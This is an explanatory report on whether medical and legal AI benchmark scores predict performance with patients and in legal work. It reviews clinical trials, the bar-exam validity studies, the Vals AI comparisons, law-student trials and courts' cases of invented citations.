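The two tests put the five systems in almost the same order, which is weak evidence that rankings carry over. But the gap between groups is much larger on HealthBench, where they averaged 91.7 and 74.8 percent, than on MedQA. The MedQA averages were 94.1 and 89.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, so a hospital that looked only at MedQA would have thought the products nearly equal.

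The clinical tools fell furthest behind on completeness, communication and awareness of context. HealthBench's rubrics reward long replies, but a doctor between appointments might prefer a short answer with references. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the answers, including those from another OpenAI model, GPT-5. The version in *Nature Medicine* (2026) adds queries from real physicians, which are closer to the tools' intended use, but its title still limits the claim to "medical benchmarks". Vishwanath and colleagues say the pressing need is for clinical trials that measure patient outcomes.

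### When the public asks the questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that scores can mislead. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

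When the models answered the scenarios alone, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group on either measure.

The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions. Some users left out important symptoms, and models often named a relevant condition that the user then left out of the final answer. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two people who described the signs of a brain haemorrhage in similar words got opposite advice. A good outcome requires at least that the user gives the facts, the model draws the right conclusion, and the user acts on it. Mistakes at each step accumulate, as they do across JurisBench's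 four stages.

Bean and colleagues also found that neither medical benchmark questions nor patients simulated by language models predicted the failures with real people. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts, so the exact figures are probably out of date. But examination questions don't involve a user, so even a perfect MedQA score would provide no evidence about two of the three links.

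*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites this study among several that found a large gap between evaluation and use. It attributes the gap to unstated assumptions rather than to bad benchmarks. One is that users will describe their symptoms clearly, and another is that a proxy such as a correct diagnosis tracks the patient's outcome. Even a well-designed benchmark cannot check the second assumption.

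### When doctors have a model to help them

Doctors can describe a case properly, but access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve their diagnostic reasoning in a randomized trial. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with GPT-4 plus their usual resources, or with the usual resources alone. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without, and chance could easily explain the difference. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Bang cites this kind of result as further evidence of the gap between knowledge and practice, but here the model's knowledge was sound and the doctors made little use of it.

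A second trial by the same group had a better result. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians cases in which the hard part was deciding what to do next. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. GPT-4 may have helped more in this trial because management questions have more parts to forget, so a list of suggestions is useful even to a doctor who already has the right idea.

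Both trials used written cases and graded the doctors' answers. Neither had patients.

### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested GPT-4o in ordinary visits. Its tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic record and warns the clinician when the model finds a possible mistake, and the clinician decides what to do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Among patients the clinics contacted afterwards, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other said they weren't feeling better, a difference that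 could be due to chance.

This study is the best evidence so far that a model can improve ordinary care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, ran it with Penda, and both had an interest in a good result. The reviewers judged care from records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more complete notes could make the care look better than it was.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read the plans preferred the revised ones. But physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients and didn't know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests didn't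 show that the revised plans detected more disease.

The two studies differ in many ways besides the outcome measure, so the Nigerian result doesn't refute the Kenyan one. But it means reviewers' ratings of written plans, which many trials and nearly all rubric benchmarks rely on, may poorly predict what happens to patients.

Measuring deaths instead would take enormous trials. Suppose that one model is better than another by as much as one standard deviation of USMLE score separates two doctors, so that death rates are $p_1 = 2.66$ percent and $p_2 = 2.51$ percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

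$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients, which is more than 150,000. That is several times the size of the whole Kenyan study, and for very sick hospital patients. Researchers therefore have to choose, as McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, point out, between outcomes that they can clearly attribute to the model and outcomes such as death that matter more to patients.

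Nobody has strictly measured how well MedQA scores predict performance with patients. Doing so would require many models with different scores, each treating enough patients to show a difference in performance. Bean and colleagues' study comes closest, but it tested three models and included no real patients.

### Filtering candidates and justifying use

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that benchmarks can help developers find promising models but can't justify putting one into use. It notes that many health AI systems with strong accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while some with modest benchmark scores have brought real benefits. The paper calls for more prospective studies.

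A test that ranks three out of four pairs of models correctly, as in Kim and Yoon's figures, is good enough to drop the weakest half of a long list. It is a poor way to choose between the top two, and it can reject good candidates, as it would have done with the models that had modest scores but real benefits. MedQA also has no users, no records to search and no doctor who might ignore the answer, and any of these can decide whether a patient benefits.

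McKinney and colleagues describe three steps for testing a model. A hospital starts with benchmarks on past data. It then runs the model on live cases without showing staff the output, so nobody can be harmed by it. Finally, it compares the model with ordinary care in a randomised trial.

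## Whether legal scores predict performance in legal work

Among American lawyers, higher bar examination scores are weakly associated with better ratings from judges who know their work. It is less clear whether a model's LawBench or LegalBench score predicts how well it does legal work. Most studies of AI in legal work compare a few products with lawyers, or compare law students with and without a model. They give good evidence that models save time and mixed evidence on whether they improve quality. Court records also give clear evidence of invented citations, which multiple-choice tests can't detect.

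### Bar examinations and lawyers

Most American states use the Uniform Bar Examination, which is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 30 percent from essays and 20 percent from two 90-minute practical tasks. Nevada used the same multiple-choice questions and practical tasks but essay questions of its own, and researchers compared the results there with ratings of lawyers' performance at work.

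Researchers invited all 1,414 people who took Nevada's bar exam between 2014 and early 2020 and joined the state's bar, and 524 took part. Each named two supervisors, two peers and a judge, who rated the lawyer from 1 to 5 on 26 skills, such as identifying the relevant facts and writing persuasively. The table shows how much higher the ratings were, as a percentage of the five-point scale, for each standard deviation increase in the lawyer's score on the first attempt.

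| Part of the examination | Supervisors | Peers | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole examination | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Essays | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Practical tasks | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, calls the link between multiple-choice scores and ratings "negligible, although positive", which may be slightly too harsh. Four percent of the scale is 0.2 points, but ratings bunch near the top (no peer gave less than 2.5), so 0.2 points could be a fair part of the difference between two lawyers. Bar scores explained at most 12 percent of the variation in any group's ratings, a correlation of up to $\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$. This is weak, but about as strong as the link between written and clinical skills scores among doctors.

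The study probably understates the link between scores and performance somewhat. It leaves out people who never passed, and lawyers who choose their own raters tend to choose people who think well of them. Both narrow the differences that a score could predict.

The practical tasks most resemble a lawyer's job, but they predicted the ratings no better than the multiple-choice questions did. Because there are only two tasks, much of a candidate's score on them may depend on luck.

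Other researchers have used professional discipline as the outcome. In a 2017 study of 7,256 Tennessee lawyers, Kinsler found that those who passed the bar on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. Anderson and Muller argued in 2019 that a lower pass mark in California would noticeably increase discipline. But only about one American lawyer in 400 faced discipline in 2019, so even a doubled risk leaves nearly everyone in both groups with a clean record. Many complaints also have little to do with legal knowledge, such as those about lawyers who don't return clients' calls.

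A very small experiment raises doubts about what the multiple-choice part measures. In 2021 Foster gave a practice version to 16 lawyers whom a rating service had named "super lawyers". None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest questions right. The lawyers had no licence at stake and may not have tried hard. Still, we would expect this result if lawyers forget rules outside their own field and look them up when needed, which might not make them worse lawyers.

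In May 2025, Nevada's Supreme Court approved a new bar exam that includes supervised work with clients (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada’s New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

The legal technology blog LawSites (2023) reported in March that OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, had passed the Uniform Bar Examination with a score around the top 10 percent of candidates. Two legal scholars, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, had tested the model with Casetext, a company whose new legal assistant ran on GPT-4. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had failed the multiple-choice part a few months earlier.

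GPT-4 scored 297, well above the pass marks of 260 to 270. The dispute was mainly about the percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Martínez traced the percentile to a February sitting of the Illinois exam. Martínez explained in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that most February candidates failed the previous July, and that people who repeat the exam tend to score lower.

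The same score fell to the 69th percentile overall and to about the 48th on the essays when compared with July candidates, according to Tech Brew (2024). It was closer to the 60th percentile among first-time test takers. Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to *Stellar or so-so?* (VnExpress).

Martínez also argued that a comparison with actual lawyers should include only the candidates who passed. This lowers the percentile further. If a score beats a fraction $p$ of all candidates and a fraction $f$ of them fail, it beats

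$$\frac{p - f}{1 - f}$$

of those who pass. Suppose GPT-4 beat 60 percent of first-time candidates and a fifth of them failed. It then beat half of the new lawyers, so its score would be typical for someone about to start practising.

GPT-4's essay percentile on the bar exam is more informative about legal work than its multiple-choice score, since junior lawyers write analysis. It is also less certain. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) point out in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the graders knew they were marking GPT-4's work, though Katz and Bommarito also asked colleagues to judge some answers blind.

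Models have improved a great deal since then. The top models on LegalBench score about eight points higher than an updated GPT-4, and passing the bar exam presumably no longer distinguishes leading models from one another.

Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes a newer test in which 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then graded a mixture of human and AI answers without knowing which was which. The AI answers won 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors also flagged the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' answers, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*.

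This is strong evidence that models can explain contract law to students at least as well as professors do when both write a single answer. But the evidence is narrow, because all 3,000 comparisons come from the same 40 questions in one subject. Explaining the law to a student also doesn't involve much of a lawyer's work, such as finding out what happened in a case.

### Seven tasks from law firms

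Vals AI compared legal products with working lawyers in two reports in 2025. The first, published in February, covered seven tasks, for which law firms supplied more than 500 examples of their own work. It tested four products: Harvey, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver. The scores below come from Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025).

| Task | Lawyers (%) | Best AI product (%) |
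|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1 | 94.8 |
| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 77.2 |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7 | 77.8 |
| Extracting data from documents | 71.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a chronology | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Marking changes to a contract (redlining) | 79.7 | lower than the lawyers |
| Researching company filings in the EDGAR database | 70.1 | 55.2 |

In its press release, Vals AI (2025) concluded that the products excelled at routine tasks and fell short on work that needed more reasoning. They were best at understanding a text they were given. The evidence for their weaknesses is weaker, since only one product, Oliver, attempted the EDGAR task.

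The lawyers came from Cognia, an alternative legal services company, according to Legal IT Insider's *vLex and Vecflow give their key takeaways*. LawSites (2025) reports that they didn't know they were part of a study and that their assignments looked like ordinary client requests. This is an advantage because people who know they are being tested may work unusually hard, but it also means that the lawyers had no reason to write for a marking scheme. The 50.3 percent for summaries may partly reflect short summaries that would have satisfied a client, much as physicians lost points on HealthBench for brief replies.

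The comparison also favours the products because the last column shows the best of up to four product scores, while the lawyers' score is a single average. This can't explain the result for summaries, where every product beat the lawyers, but it could explain the four-point lead in data extraction.

Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw. LexisNexis withdrew from every task in the February report after Vals AI had written it. The published scores therefore come only from vendors willing to have them published, which may make the field look better than it is.

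Elevate's *Debunking the Myth* (2025) objects to the popular reading of the report as proof that AI is "better than lawyers". Elevate sells legal services and so has an interest in the question, but the objection is reasonable because the report shows only that some products beat one group of lawyers on some tasks under one scoring scheme.

### Two hundred research questions

The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covers legal research. Law firms wrote 200 questions with model answers, and Vals AI later dropped one because of an error. Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

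Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them, and at least two people marked each one. They gave up to 3 points for accuracy ($A$), up to 3 for the cited authorities ($C$) and up to 2 for presentation ($F$). The score is

$$S = 0.5\,\frac{A}{3} + 0.4\,\frac{C}{3} + 0.1\,\frac{F}{2}$$

A correct and clearly written answer scores 0.60 with no citations and 0.73 if it cites some of the right sources along with others that don't support it.

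The four AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent, on average about seven points higher than the lawyers, who scored 69 percent. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71 percent, while ChatGPT and the legal products scored about 80 percent. The legal products did better than ChatGPT on citations, with 76 percent against 70, probably because they search legal databases.

Two of the published questions show large differences between lawyers and AI products that the averages conceal. One asked whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal or claim triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognised "sponsor" and "broker" as securities law terms and scored 100 percent. The AI products scored between 3 and 80 percent, and some took the question to be about real estate. The other question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit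 organisations. The AI products explained the general rule and its exceptions and scored 80 to 100 percent, while the lawyers gave a brief answer without the exceptions and scored 18 percent.

The second kind of loss seems more common. The lawyers received fewer scores of zero than the AI products did, and Vals AI suggests that the lawyers' shorter answers were often correct but incomplete. The score doesn't show whether a supervising partner would count the missing exceptions as a serious fault or simply ask for them.

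Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75 percent of questions by 31 points on average, and that the lawyers won the others by 9. These figures don't fit the overall result. Together they would give an average lead of

$$0.75 \times 31 - 0.25 \times 9 = 21$$

points, which is three times the lead that Vals AI reports. The margins may come from a different comparison, such as the best product on each question. The seven-point lead is the safer figure.

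Of the three largest legal research companies, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't enter, and vLex withdrew before publication, according to Legaltech Monitor. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind grading makes bias less likely, and contamination is less of a concern than with public benchmarks because no vendor saw the questions beforehand.

Neither report tests whether benchmark scores predict performance in legal work. In the second report, four systems scored within four points of one another, so there is almost no ranking for a benchmark to predict.

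### Law students with and without a model

Lawyers who use a model can correct its mistakes, or fail to notice them. Randomised trials measure the combined result.

Choi and colleagues ran the first such trial in the summer of 2023 at the University of Minnesota, where 59 law students completed four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. Each student could use GPT-4 on two tasks and worked without AI on the other two. Before starting, they watched about two hours of training on how to use GPT-4. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used it.

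| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a complaint | +0.17 | −24.1 |
| Drafting a contract | +0.24 | −32.1 |
| Writing a section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1 |
| Writing a memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8 |

Only the improvement in contracts was statistically significant, and it was smaller than the difference between a B and a B+. The time savings were much clearer. On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, weaker students gained the most in quality, while fast and slow students saved similar amounts of time.

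The memo is the most informative task here because it requires analysis close to what a bar essay tests. Students had to read four cases and advise a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product. GPT-4 had passed the bar examination comfortably, but students who used it wrote no better memos than those who didn't. This may be because GPT-4 was only average at essays, or because these students could already do the analysis.

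A weakness of the trial is that 22 students dropped out and others replaced them. If students dropped out because they disliked a particular task or working without GPT-4, the two groups may have differed by the end.

A second trial had better results for quality. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan six tasks. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, which searches a legal database before it answers. LawSites (2025) gives the main figures:

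- Quality rose on four of the six tasks, by 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview and by 8 to 15 percent with Vincent AI.
- Students finished five of the six tasks faster, saving 12 to 28 percent of their time with o1-preview and 14 to 37 percent with Vincent AI.
- Work done with o1-preview contained 11 invented facts or sources in total, and work done with Vincent AI contained 3.

Most of the quality gains were in clarity, organisation and professional tone. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three tasks, but evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. A partner might therefore trust a memo more because it is better organised, even if it is no more accurate.

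Each tool produced about 254 pieces of work, so o1-preview made about one fabrication per 23 pieces and Vincent AI about one per 85. Vincent AI's database search is a plausible reason for the difference, but with only 14 fabrications in total, chance could also explain it.

The newer model helped more, but this doesn't show that scores predict performance in legal work. The two trials used different tasks and students, and two trials are too few to establish a trend.

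Tools built for one job may give better results. The 2026 trial *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* tested an assistant for reviewing debt cases in which the court can rule for the creditor by default because the defendant never responded. It reports significant gains in both speed and accuracy, and may be the first trial on a legal task to do so. It also cites an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. Highlighting the important passages of a complaint cut the students' time by 30 percent without lowering quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Benchmark scores don't measure the form in which a model gives its help, which can matter as much as how much law the model knows.

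Schwarcz also said on the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students in a later trial who used AI early in an assignment did better afterwards, even without it. That counts against the worry that early use always weakens a student's own reasoning.

### Invented citations

Courts have been sanctioning lawyers since late 2022 for citing cases that don't exist or don't support the argument. In October 2025 Vals AI wrote that more than 370 filings with invented citations or faulty AI analysis had been reported worldwide. By June 2026 Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing every year. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the growth must come from more people using AI and more judges looking for the problem, so the counts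 don't show that models are inventing more citations.

However, other evidence suggests that newer models don't reliably solve the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations didn't fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. General legal ability improved over the same period, so it can evidently improve without citations becoming more reliable.

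Tools that search legal databases are more reliable than general models but still make errors. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research products, some of which had been advertised as free of hallucinations. The products gave false or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries, while general models did so at least 58 percent of the time in an earlier study. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with these results because the products have since changed. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

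Multiple-choice tests can't detect invented citations, because the model only picks an option and never names its source. An average score also hides how often rare mistakes appear in long documents. The arithmetic is the same as for all-pass scores. If a model invents one citation in a hundred, independently, 26 percent of its briefs with 30 citations will contain at least one invented citation. About a quarter of those briefs could therefore get a lawyer into trouble, even though 99 percent accuracy would lead almost any benchmark.

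Checking citations with another model helps only partly. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4 percent of the errors, with an F-score of 55.0 percent. If both figures cover the same items, the share of its alarms that were right is

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.55 \times 0.844}{2 \times 0.844 - 0.55} \approx 0.41$$

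About six in ten alarms were false, and one error in six went undetected. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. A lawyer might accept false alarms in order to catch a fabricated case, but a person still has to check for the remaining errors. Liu and colleagues add that checking is harder for AI systems and litigants without subscriptions to commercial legal databases.

Regulators have responded by making lawyers responsible for checking AI output. California requires its courts to adopt AI policies that cover invented material, and its state bar has proposed a rule that lawyers must verify every authority they cite.

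### Comparing scores with graded legal work

None of these studies compares the LawBench or LegalBench scores of many models with expert grades for the same models' legal work. Kim and Yoon made a similar comparison for medical benchmarks. Thomson Reuters, which has its own benchmark to promote, claims in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) that there is a "consistent and measurable gap" between benchmark scores and real legal work. Even if that is right, the models could rank in the same order on both.

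Some of the data needed to test whether legal scores predict performance in legal work already exists. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* lists scores for 149 models, and PLawBench and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark grade longer pieces of work. Correlating these scores would be an easy start, but it would mostly compare one benchmark with another, and language models grade much of the longer work.

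A proper study could go like this:

1. Choose about 40 models, from weak to strong, including several with extra legal training. In medicine, rankings failed most clearly for fine-tuned models.
2. Collect unpublished tasks from law firms and legal aid offices, such as advising a client, reviewing a contract and drafting a claim. Some clients should leave out important facts.
3. Have practising lawyers grade the results blind, with separate marks for legal accuracy, completeness and invented citations. The graders should also mark work by experienced lawyers.
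4. Correlate the grades with each benchmark, one kind of task at a time, and check whether a legal benchmark predicts them better than a general one does.

A correlation estimated from only a few models is imprecise. The correlation between MedQA scores and performance on clinical tasks was about 0.59. If a study of ten models found the same correlation for a legal benchmark, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.89, so the study would not rule out a correlation of zero. With 40 models, the interval would be roughly 0.34 to 0.76.

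Grading 40 models on 50 tasks produces 2,000 documents to review. At half an hour each, that takes 1,000 hours of lawyers' time, even if only one lawyer grades each document. A randomised trial of lawyers using all 40 models would cost far more. Researchers could instead pick three models from different parts of the ranking and assign lawyers to work with one of them or with none. If lawyers using the highest-ranked model didn't produce the best work, its lead on the benchmark would be a poor reason to buy it.
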